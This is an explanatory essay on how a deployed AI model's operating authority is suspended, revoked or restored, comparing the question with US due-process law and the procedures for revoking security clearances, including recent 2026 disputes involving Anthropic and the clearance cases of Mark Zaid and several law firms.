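# Evidence, appeal and reinstatement when a deployed AI model loses its authorization

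## What does it mean for a deployed AI model to lose authorized access?

Someone has authorized a deployed AI model to run in a particular system, with particular data and tools, and can usually withdraw that authorization. On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic instead cut off every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI.

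Fable 5 had been out for three days when the government imposed restrictions. The affected models lost their operating authority, which is permission to use a model in a given system with given data and tools. The loss first affected Anthropic, the vendor that develops and supplies the models. It also affected deployers, the agencies, contractors and firms that run a model in their own work, and end users, who depend on those deployers and often do not know which model is behind the service. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), the government lifted its restrictions a few weeks later, after working out guardrails with the company.

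### The layers of access

Access can end at several levels, from a single login up to a whole market, and a different person holds the switch at each.

The lowest level at which a model can lose access is the credential. A model that acts as an agent, taking steps in other software on a user's behalf, logs in to databases, mailboxes or code repositories with keys that the deployer's administrators issue. If they cancel a key, the model still runs and answers questions, but it can no longer use the system that the key opened. The vendor controls the key that the deployer uses to reach the model, and cancelling that key stops the deployer's whole application. Standards for these controls are new. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a project on the subject for the National Institute of Standards and Technology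 (NIST), the US standards agency. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would adapt existing login protocols and log what agents do, so that an auditor could trace an action to the person who delegated the permission.

Authorization can also apply one level up, to the system that contains the model. A US federal agency may not run an information system until a senior manager, the authorizing official, has accepted its risks and issued an authorization to operate. The same official can rescind the authorization, and a denial halts all activity on a system that is already running (NIST, 2021). Because the authorization belongs to the system and not to the model inside it, an agency that runs one model in five systems can lose the use of it in one and keep it in the other four. The agency can also lose the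 use of a model because of a fault elsewhere in the system, such as a badly secured database.

A contracting officer, who signs for the government agency buying the model, can suspend work, end the contract early or let it lapse, which stops the model's use for whatever that contract covered. A supply-chain exclusion is a much broader government order that bars a company's products from government systems and from contractors' work on those systems. The Defense Department can issue one under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) write in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that the statute requires a specific finding that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a covered system. They read it as covering only products and services bound for the Pentagon, so a contractor could keep using the excluded product in its other business. The Pentagon designated Anthropic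 a supply chain risk in early 2026, after a dispute over military use of its Claude models. DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 by late June amid that dispute.

The Commerce Department administers export controls, which depend on who the user is. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country, so an export order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees. American customers formally keep their access under such an order, but in June they lost it too because the vendor had switched off access for everyone.

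A model loses access most widely when a regulator orders it off the market. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand that the vendor of a general-purpose model (one that can serve many different tasks) restrict, withdraw or recall it. A withdrawal stops new supply, while a recall also covers copies already in use, including those of deployers who never had a complaint.

Restoring access at one level does not restore it at the others. The export restrictions were gone by the end of the summer, but in September the Pentagon official Emil Michael said Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

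### Suspension, revocation, non-renewal and buying elsewhere

A suspension temporarily removes a model's authority to operate while someone examines the matter. A revocation has no end date and follows an official's decision, after weighing the evidence, against the model or its vendor. In a non-renewal, the permission reaches its end date and isn't extended. Sometimes a customer just buys a different product next time. In all four cases, users see only that the model stops answering. Labels can also mislead, because a suspension with no deadline and no stated condition for lifting it has the same effect as a revocation, even though nobody has ruled on the evidence.

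In the United States, the Constitution requires a hearing for only some of these losses. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on the states. Companies count as persons for this purpose but AI models do not, so any right to be heard belongs to the vendor or the deployer. The limit applies only to governments, so when a private hospital drops a model or a vendor closes a customer's account, the other party has only the rights that its contract and ordinary law give it.

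Before deciding whether a procedure was fair, a court asks whether the person had a protected interest, such as property, to lose. Property in this sense includes any benefit to which a law or contract gives someone a legitimate claim. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university in Wisconsin declined to renew David Roth's one-year teaching contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court ruled against Roth because neither his contract nor state law entitled him to a second year, and a hope of renewal is not property. On the same day, in *Perry v. Sindermann*, the Court let a Texas professor try to prove that his college's handbook and practices had amounted to a promise of continued employment. A vendor whose contract expires is usually in Roth's position. But if its permission lasts until an official shows good cause to end it, the vendor has a property interest, and revoking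 the permission requires a hearing. Suspending it does too, though the hearing may come afterward.

Liberty includes a person's freedom to work in their trade without the government branding them unfit for it. Since *Paul v. Davis* (1976), a person claiming a loss of this liberty must show that they lost some legal right or status in addition to being insulted. In *Old Dominion Dairy v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the federal appeals court in Washington applied this rule to a contractor. Military officials had turned down a dairy supplier for lacking integrity without first telling it of the charge, and the court held that they had to give the company notice and a chance to answer.

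This is why excluding a vendor differs from choosing not to buy from it, even when the vendor loses the same sale either way. Judge Rita Lin relied on much the same distinction in August 2026, when she ruled on the government's measures against Anthropic. FedScoop reported that she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, but found that the broader measures had denied the company the notice that due process requires.

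Once there is a protected interest, the government has to give notice specific enough to answer. "Safety concerns" alone would be hard to rebut, but a vendor can respond to a list of the disputed outputs and the model version (one fixed set of trained weights) that produced them. The government then has to give the vendor a chance to respond, which may be by letter rather than in court. The person who decides should be neutral, with no stake in the result and no prior commitment to either side.

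### How much process: *Mathews v. Eldridge*

None of this settles how elaborate the hearing must be, or whether it must come before the loss. For that, American courts mostly turn to *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge was receiving federal disability benefits when officials, after reviewing his medical reports, wrote to say that his disability had ended. They gave reasons and let him reply in writing. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing in person before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court disagreed, and set out three factors to weigh:

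1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the extra safeguard.

The Court thought that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not go only to people on the edge of subsistence, and that disputes about disability turned mainly on medical documents, which people can contest on paper. It also thought that hearings for everyone would be expensive. It therefore held that a written exchange before benefits ended and a full hearing afterward, with back pay for those who won, were enough. Justice William Brennan dissented, pointing out that Eldridge had meanwhile lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession. Back pay does not undo such losses, and a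 vendor that regains access after a year has a similar complaint, because its customers may have switched to other vendors.

To see how the factors apply to a model, suppose that a state health department licenses triage software for hospitals and that a statute lets it withdraw a license only for good cause. One emergency room uses a model that ranks arriving patients by urgency. A nurse reports that in a single week the model ranked three patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, near the bottom of the queue. The department wants the model turned off that afternoon.

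The first consideration is the private interest. The hospital would need nurses to rank patients again, and waits would grow. The vendor would lose revenue and probably some of its reputation with other hospitals. Patients also have a great deal at stake, but they would probably have no right to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no such right when the government withdrew the home's certification, because the action affected them only indirectly.

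The risk of error is considerable. The model may be bad at spotting sepsis, or the hospital's own software may have been giving it blood-pressure readings that were two hours old, a fault that would also cause errors in any replacement. Checking the logs could settle this in a day or two, so a written reply from the hospital and the vendor would help a lot. Oral testimony with cross-examination would add less because, as in Eldridge's case, the dispute is mostly about records.

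The risk that a patient dies tonight weighs against this. That risk would normally justify switching the model off at once, with written notice the same day and a reply within the week. The case for doing so is weaker if a less drastic precaution is available, such as having a nurse recheck every patient the model ranks low. If the department wants to go from a suspension to a revocation, the factors favor a prior hearing, meaning notice and a chance to respond before the revocation takes effect. The model is already off and no longer endangers patients, so the state has lost its best reason to act before hearing a response. Its remaining reason is the cost of a hearing, which is small for one product.

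The test has well-known weaknesses. It doesn't specify how much weight each factor gets, so two judges can agree on every fact about the triage model and still disagree about the result. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that it measures a procedure mainly by accuracy and cost and leaves out the dignity of the person affected. That objection has less force when the parties are a software company and a hospital. The second factor poses a more practical problem for AI. In Eldridge's case, the lawyers could at least argue about how often disability appeals succeeded. There is no comparable record for AI models, so anyone applying the test has to guess how often officials switch off the wrong one.

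### Has anyone written a procedure for models?

As of early December 2026, no public body appears to have adopted a procedure specifically for revoking a model's authority to operate, though agencies may have unpublished internal rules. The EU has powers over models themselves, but these govern whether a vendor may supply a model in the European market, not whether a particular hospital or ministry may keep running it in a particular system.

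The closest American rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It lets the government run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chooses. The government may also suspend use of the model "at any time", according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The June draft had allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which tied the suspension to a fault and suggested how it would end.

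The same draft required some elements of due process before a contractor could be charged for decommissioning a model, but not before the model was shut down. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the contractor would owe decommissioning costs only if it had received specific written notice of a breach of the clause's "unbiased AI principles" and had failed to fix the breach. The government also had to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding.

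Ordinary cloud software gets more protection against sudden loss of authorization than language models do. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the federal program that certifies cloud services for government use, tested whether providers answered its security emails. Ten services failed to respond, although FedRAMP had emailed them five times and asked their agency customers for help reaching them (FedRAMP, 2026). On July 22 it published their names and gave them until August 4 to submit a plan to fix the problem. Any that did not would lose their certification on August 5. FedRAMP's current rules also require it to state in urgent messages what will happen to a provider that fails to act (FedRAMP, 2026). The comparison is imperfect, since a failure to answer email is easier to prove than a model's danger, and revocation is more serious than suspension. Still, providers that ignored five emails got two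 weeks' warning and a way to keep their certification, while the right to suspend a language model "at any time" guarantees neither.

Anyone who has to fill that gap faces three questions. What proof should an official need before withdrawing a model's operating authority, and is a failed automated test enough? What appeal should there be, and should someone other than that official decide it? How should a vendor or deployer get the authority restored if the fault has been fixed or never existed?

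## How does a person lose a security clearance, and how can they contest it?

US agencies have been withdrawing people's access to state secrets since the early Cold War, and have developed hearings, written criteria and a large body of decisions for doing so. A security clearance is an official finding that someone may see classified information up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. Like a model's operating authority, a clearance is required for the work to continue, and losing it hurts the employer as well as the holder.

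The procedure depends on whom the person works for. Employees of defense contractors get the fullest version, with a hearing before an administrative judge of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), part of the Pentagon's legal staff. The rules are in the Department of Defense directive *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) and have changed little since. CustomsMobile, a website that copies federal regulations, still showed the same deadline for answering charges in August 2026.

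### From a report to a ruling

Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance works for a company that makes radar parts. After a divorce she stops paying $40,000 of credit card debt, and on her next security questionnaire she answers "no" when asked about overdue accounts. The government may learn of the debts from its automated credit checks or from her employer, because contractors must report adverse information about cleared staff.

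Senior Pentagon officials can suspend her clearance at once if they have a reasonable basis to conclude that her access poses "an imminent threat to the national interest". To lift the suspension, they need new information that "conclusively demonstrates" that the threat is over, so a suspension is much easier to impose than to end. Overdue credit cards alone would seldom look like an imminent threat, and she might well keep her access during her case.

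The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which investigates and vets most cleared people, then decides whether it can affirmatively find that her clearance is "clearly consistent with the national interest". If it can't, she receives a statement of reasons, the written notice of the grounds for revoking her clearance. She must answer each allegation separately and under oath, and a general denial doesn't count. If she misses the deadline, she can lose the clearance without a hearing.

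At the hearing, a government lawyer called Department Counsel has to prove any facts the engineer disputes. If she admits the debts but says she misread the question about them, Department Counsel must show that her false answer was deliberate. DOHA judges require only "substantial evidence" of this, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate. That is a lower standard than "more likely than not." The engineer has to prove anything that excuses or outweighs the conduct, and she carries the "ultimate burden of persuasion" on whether she should keep the clearance.

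A person contesting the loss of her clearance before a judge can bring a lawyer at her own expense, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. But the judge may consider a confidential informant's statement that she cannot test, or a classified record that she cannot see, if she gets as full a summary as national security permits. If the judge considers such evidence, only the head of the department can make the final decision against her, after personally reviewing the record.

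Either side can appeal the judge's decision to DOHA's Appeal Board. The Board accepts no new evidence. It checks whether the record reasonably supports the judge's findings, whether the judge followed the required procedures, and whether the conclusions were arbitrary or contrary to law. It also defers to the judge on which witnesses to believe. If the judge did not believe the engineer's claim that she misread the form, the Board is unlikely to rule in her favor.

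| Stage | Time limit | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | None, but officials must expedite the case | Officials need a reasonable basis for concluding that there is an imminent threat |
| Statement of reasons | None | The government cannot affirmatively find that access is clearly consistent with the national interest |
| Written answer | 20 days from receipt | The employee admits or denies each allegation and asks for a hearing if she wants one |
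| Decision on paper, if neither side wants a hearing | 30 days to respond to the government's file | Same burdens as at a hearing |
| Hearing | At least 15 days' notice | The government proves disputed facts; the employee proves mitigation and must persuade the judge |
| Appeal Board | Notice within 15 days of the decision and brief within 45; reply 20 days after receiving the brief | The side that appeals must identify a harmful error in the record |

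An employee who wins can claim lost earnings only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that the department's gross negligence caused the loss. An employee who loses must wait a year before reapplying.

DOHA's published decisions, which omit names, show how long this process can take. In ISCR Case No. 25-00403, the Pentagon had refused someone a clearance and issued its statement of reasons on May 7, 2025. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Appeal Board Decision* (2026) is dated April 15, 2026, 343 days later. The deadlines in the table, plus the 20 days Department Counsel has to request a hearing, total between four and four and a half months, even if both sides use every day. So unless someone obtained long extensions, more than half of the time went on steps with no fixed deadline, such as assigning a judge and writing the decision. The applicant had no lawyer, while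 a deputy chief Department Counsel appeared for the government. For a newcomer, a delay this long postpones a job. If officials had suspended the engineer's clearance at the outset, she would have spent nearly a year without classified work.

### What the judge weighs

The criteria come from Security Executive Agent Directive 4, in force since June 2017. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *SEAD 4* replaced all earlier criteria with a single set for the whole executive branch. It has thirteen guidelines, each about one area of concern:

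- allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference;
- sexual behavior, personal conduct (which includes honesty) and finances;
- alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and criminal conduct;
- handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

Each guideline explains why its subject matters for security, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and others that may mitigate the concern. Debt matters because someone short of money may be tempted to sell secrets, and because ignoring bills can be a sign of poor self-control. A cause largely beyond the engineer's control, as a divorce may be, counts in her favor if she acted responsibly afterward. Keeping to a repayment plan would also help, especially if she began it before the statement of reasons arrived.

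The false answer comes under personal conduct, and it may be harder to mitigate than the debt. One mitigating condition is a prompt, good-faith effort to correct the falsehood before anyone confronted her with the facts. She can't use that condition if she waited until an investigator showed her the credit report. Even if she pays off all her cards, she could still lose her clearance over the false answer on the questionnaire.

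The judge then steps back to consider the "whole person". There are nine factors:

1. the nature, extent and seriousness of the conduct;
2. the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were doing;
3. how often it happened and how recently;
4. the person's age and maturity at the time;
5. whether they took part voluntarily;
6. rehabilitation and other lasting changes in behavior;
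7. the motive;
8. the potential for pressure, coercion or blackmail;
9. the likelihood that it will happen again.

Favorable evidence counts too. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) describes the aim as deciding whether the individual is "an acceptable security risk". None of the factors has a numerical weight, so two judges can differ over similar facts.

Under the U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines*, any doubt in a close case "is resolved in favor of the national security". A judge who thinks the engineer is probably trustworthy, but still has a real doubt, should rule against her. A criminal court would instead give the defendant the benefit of the doubt.

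### Where these rights come from

William Greene had weaker protections when he lost his clearance in 1953. Greene was an aeronautical engineer and the general manager of a company that did secret work for the armed forces. Officials accused him of associating with Communists. He had hearings in 1952 and 1954, the first with a lawyer and witnesses, but the case against him rested partly on statements he never saw from informants he never met. He lost his $18,000 job and later worked as a draftsman for $4,400.

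In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when government action seriously injures someone and depends on disputed facts, that person must be able to see the evidence and have a chance to show that it is untrue. But the Court decided the case on the narrower ground that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized a program that took away people's jobs without letting them confront their accusers. It did not hold that the Constitution required the government to give people these protections in clearance cases.

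President Dwight Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which the DOHA directive carries out. It gave contractors' employees the chance Greene had lacked to cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for secret evidence, and guaranteed them written reasons, a personal appearance and the option of a lawyer. Under the order, a decision against an employee must state the finding on each allegation and is "in no sense" a judgment on the person's loyalty. However, a department head can revoke access without these procedures after personally determining that they "cannot be invoked consistently with the national security", and nobody can challenge that determination within the system.

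Executive Order 12968, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, gave federal employees and members of the armed forces a way to contest the loss of a clearance. They get a written explanation, the documents behind it on request, a chance to reply and appear in person, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. They have no right to cross-examine witnesses, and the order provides that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

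The 1995 order requires the personal appearance to take place before an authority "other than the investigating entity", but DCSA, the main investigator, had been holding these hearings itself. On February 6, 2026, Earl Matthews, general counsel of the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name for itself), stopped them. His *Legal Determination* (2026) declared void any decision that DCSA had based on its own hearing. He also found that DCSA had failed to honor people's rights to counsel and witnesses, and had not handed over evidence in time.

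The cases went to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). People who lost may now get a remedy if the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) denied them due process, but some who won could face a second hearing if DOHA finds a reasonable likelihood that the result impaired national security. A Justice Department opinion of May 11 applied the same reasoning to Pentagon intelligence units that investigate their own staff, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026).

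Even DOHA is only partly independent. The same general counsel designates the government's lawyers, the judges and the members of the Appeal Board, though the directive requires the general counsel to ensure that the judges and board members can decide impartially. Some programs don't offer a hearing. In January 2026, the Air Force replaced hearings over its special access programs, which protect especially sensitive secrets, with written appeals, according to Federal News Network's *Air Force ends hearings for SAP appeals, raising due process questions* (2026).

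### *Egan* and *Webster*: can a court step in?

For someone who has lost at every stage inside the executive branch, the main obstacle to suing is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a submarine base in Washington state, where every job required a clearance. The Navy refused him one because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them and his past drinking, and then dismissed him. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that reviews dismissals of federal employees. The question was whether the Board could decide for itself whether the Navy had been right to refuse the clearance.

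The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that it could not. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that the president's power to control access to secrets comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief and doesn't depend on a statute. Nobody has a right to a clearance. Granting one means predicting how a person will behave, perhaps under pressure, and outsiders without experience in protecting secrets are badly placed to review that prediction.

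The standards of proof also differed. The Board normally required agencies to justify a dismissal by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that the grounds are more likely true than not. An agency may refuse a clearance on much less evidence, because any doubt counts against the applicant. If the Board had applied its usual standard, it would have ordered agencies to trust people they had real doubts about.

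The ruling in *Egan* is narrower than its reputation suggests. The Court interpreted a statute about one board's powers, and Egan brought no constitutional claim. The Board could still check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether it had followed the required procedures. The Court also said that judges are traditionally reluctant to intervene in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which leaves Congress free to provide for review. In dissent, Justice Byron White argued that Congress had already done so by giving dismissed employees a hearing.

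Four months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court considered the case of a technician whom the CIA had dismissed after he told it that he was gay. A statute let the agency's director dismiss any employee whenever he thought it advisable, and the Court held that judges could not review that decision under the statute. But they could hear the technician's claim that his dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred such claims.

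Lawyers still dispute whether *Webster* covers clearances, because the case concerned a job and a statute, while the president claims a power over clearances that comes directly from the Constitution. In *NFFE v. Greenberg* (1993), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was willing to consider a constitutional challenge to questions on a clearance form. But in *Lee v. Garland* (2024), it refused to review an FBI agent's constitutional claims about losing his clearance after polygraph tests. One way to reconcile the two decisions is that courts may review the government's general methods but not its decision about an individual.

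Courts also disagree about whether *Egan* takes away their power to hear clearance cases. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, ruled against a former employee but called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). On that view, a court can hear a clearance case, though *Egan* may still require it to rule for the government.

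### The lawyers' cases of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of a list of people, including Hillary Clinton, Kamala Harris and Joe Biden, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The list also included Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Zaid sued in May, alleging retaliation for his legal work. In December Judge Amir Ali barred the government from applying the order to Zaid. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance* (2025) quotes Ali's description of the case as "the government's retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers". The government restored the clearance while it appealed, but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke it again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive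 Office of the President et al*.

Other presidential orders targeted law firms associated with Trump's opponents. They suspended the lawyers' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and pressured their clients who held government contracts. Four firms sued: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. All four won in the district court, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In the Perkins Coie case, Howell (2025) wrote in *Memorandum Opinion* that no president had issued such orders before. The Justice Department said on March 2, 2026 that it would drop its appeals, but it then reversed itself and the court let it continue, according to Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

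The D.C. Circuit heard both disputes on May 14, 2026. In the law firms' case, a government lawyer read *Egan* about as broadly as possible, arguing that courts cannot review the president's revocation of a clearance, whatever the reason for it. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*, that would include revocations based on the holder's race or religion, or on a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

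Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, argued that the case differed from earlier ones because there had been no real clearance decision for the court to defer to. Normally an agency investigates and weighs the evidence before anything reaches the president. Here the president announced the result first, and Zaid got no notice, interview or appeal. Judge Neomi Rao was skeptical. Law&Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'* reported that Rao read one of the court's precedents as barring judges from reviewing the substance of a revocation at all. Rao also asked what would change if a president first repealed the executive orders on procedure and then made an individual decision. Lowell replied that a court could still examine how the president had acted. No ruling appears to have followed in either dispute as of early December 2026, and until one does, their district court victories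 protect Zaid and the firms.

### Should judges stay out?

Supporters of a broad reading of *Egan* can point out that wrongly granting a clearance can do more harm than wrongly refusing one. A wrongful refusal means one person loses a job, while a wrongful grant may lose the country agents or codes that it can't replace, and it may not find out for years. A judge sees one applicant at a time, usually a sympathetic one, and will feel a wrongful refusal more than a wrongful grant.

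A trial could also force the government to reveal how it learned something in order to defend a revocation, and an agency that can't risk that would have to drop the revocation. An exception for bad motives might not stay small, because almost anyone who loses a clearance can allege a bad motive and demand documents to prove it. In its February 2026 brief in Zaid's case, the Justice Department argued on constitutional grounds that access to secrets belongs to the executive branch and that courts can't second-guess its decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026).

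Critics answer that *Egan* did not decide this. Louis Fisher, a constitutional scholar at the Library of Congress, argued in 2009 that the Court had decided the case by interpreting a statute, and that later courts had mistaken its remarks about presidential power for its holding. Critics also argue that a judge hearing a retaliation claim has to determine why the government acted, as courts routinely do in dismissal cases, and doesn't have to predict anything. If no court can ever review the government's reasons, the procedures won since *Greene* depend on the goodwill of the officials they are supposed to restrain. Those officials would also have a great deal of power over what several million people who need a clearance for their work say and whom they represent.

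The defenders have the stronger argument in ordinary cases, such as the engineer's, where the dispute is about how far to trust someone, but their argument is much weaker in Zaid's. The president's reasons were public, no agency had assessed Zaid individually, and Ali's order left agencies free to revoke the clearance through their normal process. It is hard to see what secret the court would have risked exposing, or what expert prediction it would have risked overriding, by hearing his case. The harder cases are those in which an agency did investigate but may also have held a grudge.

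### When the company loses its clearance

A company also needs a clearance, called a facility clearance, from DCSA before it can do classified work. DCSA looks at who owns the company, whether its senior managers hold personal clearances and how well it protects classified material. If a foreign buyer acquires control, or inspectors find serious failures, DCSA can "invalidate" the clearance. The company can generally finish its current classified work but can't take on more until it fixes the problem. If it doesn't, DCSA can revoke the clearance.

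The company has no equivalent of the DOHA hearing, because Executive Order 10865 protects only "an individual". If the radar company loses its facility clearance, the engineer no longer needs access to secrets. The Department of Defense directive does not apply to a clearance withdrawn for that reason, so the engineer can lose access without a hearing despite a perfect record, even though a colleague accused of lying on a form would get one.

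### Canada's outside reviewer

In Canada, a public servant who is dismissed or demoted solely for lack of a clearance can complain to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which is independent of the department that refused the clearance and took over this work in 2019. A supplier who loses a government contract for the same reason can also complain. The agency can see classified files that the complainant can't, apart from cabinet secrets. It gives the complainant a summary of the case against them, investigates in private and reports its findings.

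But the agency can only make recommendations. In *Thomson v. Canada* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a deputy minister could refuse a clearance even though the agency's predecessor had investigated and recommended granting it. A DOHA judge, by contrast, can order the department that made the disputed decision to restore a clearance, even though the judge works for that department.

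## How consistent is clearance adjudication, and how well does it fit AI models?

Copying the security clearance procedure for AI models makes sense only if that procedure gives similar people similar results. The evidence is patchy, partly because agencies have kept poor records, but it points to three problems. People get different procedures depending on who employs them. Adjudicators, the officials who decide clearance cases, sometimes disagree about the same facts. Agencies don't always accept each other's decisions.

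### Different procedures for the same loss

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 17 months comparing how the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security revoke clearances. For GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2014), the auditors read the executive orders, the agencies' manuals and the letters that employees received, and interviewed officials. They left out the intelligence agencies. These were the procedures they found:

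| | Contractor's employee | Pentagon civilian or service member | Homeland Security employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Before the decision to revoke | After it, as part of an appeal | After it, as part of an appeal |
| Who holds the hearing | A DOHA judge, who decides the case | A DOHA judge, who only makes a recommendation | A senior security official, who decides the first appeal |
| Cross-examination | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, since 2007 | Depended on the part of the department |
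| Final appeal | DOHA's Appeal Board | Usually a board run by the person's own service | The department's Security Appeals Board |

The timing of the hearing matters because people can lose their jobs while they wait for it. A contractor's engineer could explain her debts to a judge while she still had her clearance, but a Navy civilian with the same debts could respond only by letter until after losing the clearance. The judge then sent a recommendation to the Navy's board, which could ignore it, and the employee generally never saw the recommendation. Army and Air Force boards issued their final decisions in a short memorandum, while a contractor's employee got a full written analysis.

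GAO also found practices that might have broken the government's rules. The Coast Guard told its service members that "you may not have an attorney or anyone else with you", although an executive order gave them the right to a lawyer at their own expense. The Navy encouraged commanders to send its board new material after the hearing, and no rule required anyone to show it to the employee. The Army's board obtained its own credit reports on people with debts and gave them copies only on request. Homeland Security's inspector general had found that an official helped decide an appeal by someone in his chain of command.

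Nobody knew how many people these practices affected. The Pentagon had revoked the clearances of more than 16,000 civilians and service members in five years, but its database recorded fewer than 3,000 statements of reasons because staff had left the field blank. Homeland Security did not count employees who resigned before a decision. Only 24 of its employees appealed to the final board in fiscal 2013, and one got the clearance back.

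By June 2025, GAO had closed nine of its 13 recommendations. Closing a recommendation did not always mean employees had gained anything. Homeland Security, for example, ended inconsistent access to cross-examination in 2015 by denying it to everyone. The Army did not add a duty to share new documents to its regulation until April 2025. GAO's biggest recommendation, which is still open, was for the Director of National Intelligence to examine whether one revocation process should replace the separate ones for contractors and government staff. In 2024 the director's office replied by citing two documents that, according to GAO, did not address the question.

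The Pentagon has changed its mind about merging the services' appeal boards. The secretary of defense ordered a merger in 2011, but the services resisted. ClearanceJobs reported that a later plan would have given DOHA judges the final say in employees' cases by September 2022, but in June 2025 officials told GAO that the department had decided against merging the boards. DCSA's *Appeal an Investigation Decision* describes another reform, which gave people a hearing before the final determination. The Pentagon's general counsel stopped those DCSA hearings in February 2026. In May, according to ClearanceJobs, the Justice Department said that someone outside the investigation can take "a fresh view of the evidence".

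GAO's *Security Clearances* (1992) reported that about 11,500 people in the Army, Navy and Air Force, 70% of those suspended for security reasons, never had their cases sent to the central clearance offices and stayed suspended indefinitely without a ruling. An AI model suspended under the GSA's contract clause could end up in the same position.

### Different results on similar facts

The most direct test of adjudicators' consistency is more than 25 years old. In *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense*, Carney and Marshall-Mies (2000) gave 14 senior adjudicators and one administrative judge the same 13 case files, one for each guideline, and asked them to grant or refuse a clearance. They chose difficult cases. On average, 81% sided with the majority.

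Because there were only two possible answers, 15 people tossing coins would score about 60% on the same measure. The case-by-case results imply that two participants picked at random would have disagreed about one case in four. The group was unanimous on two files and split evenly on one, which concerned alcohol. Participants disagreed mostly because the evidence conflicted, as when a medical expert's opinion contradicted the rest of the file, rather than because the guidelines were unclear. They rated the guidelines easy to apply even in the cases that divided them most.

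The official outcome was available for nine cases. Most participants agreed with it in six, and they split evenly in one. In the other two, more than 85% would have refused a clearance that the government had granted. One of those clearances went to someone who had expressed a preference for another country but had done none of the things that the guidelines listed as signs of it. Only 15 people took part, and ordinary cases would divide them less. But they averaged 12 years' experience, so lack of practice can't explain the disagreement. The following year, GAO's *DOD Personnel* (2001) called for more consistency in top secret decisions.

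*An Analysis of Clearance Review Decisions* (Crawford, Youpa and Hagan, 2000) makes a larger comparison, using 742 real appeals in which a DOHA judge heard a service member or civilian employee and a service board then decided. The board disagreed with the judge in 152 cases, or one in five, and in 120 of those it refused a clearance that the judge would have granted. It refused 44% of the clearances the judge recommended granting and granted 7% of those the judge recommended refusing. Only the judge had met the person, so the board's 44% refusal rate is hard to defend as a better reading of character.

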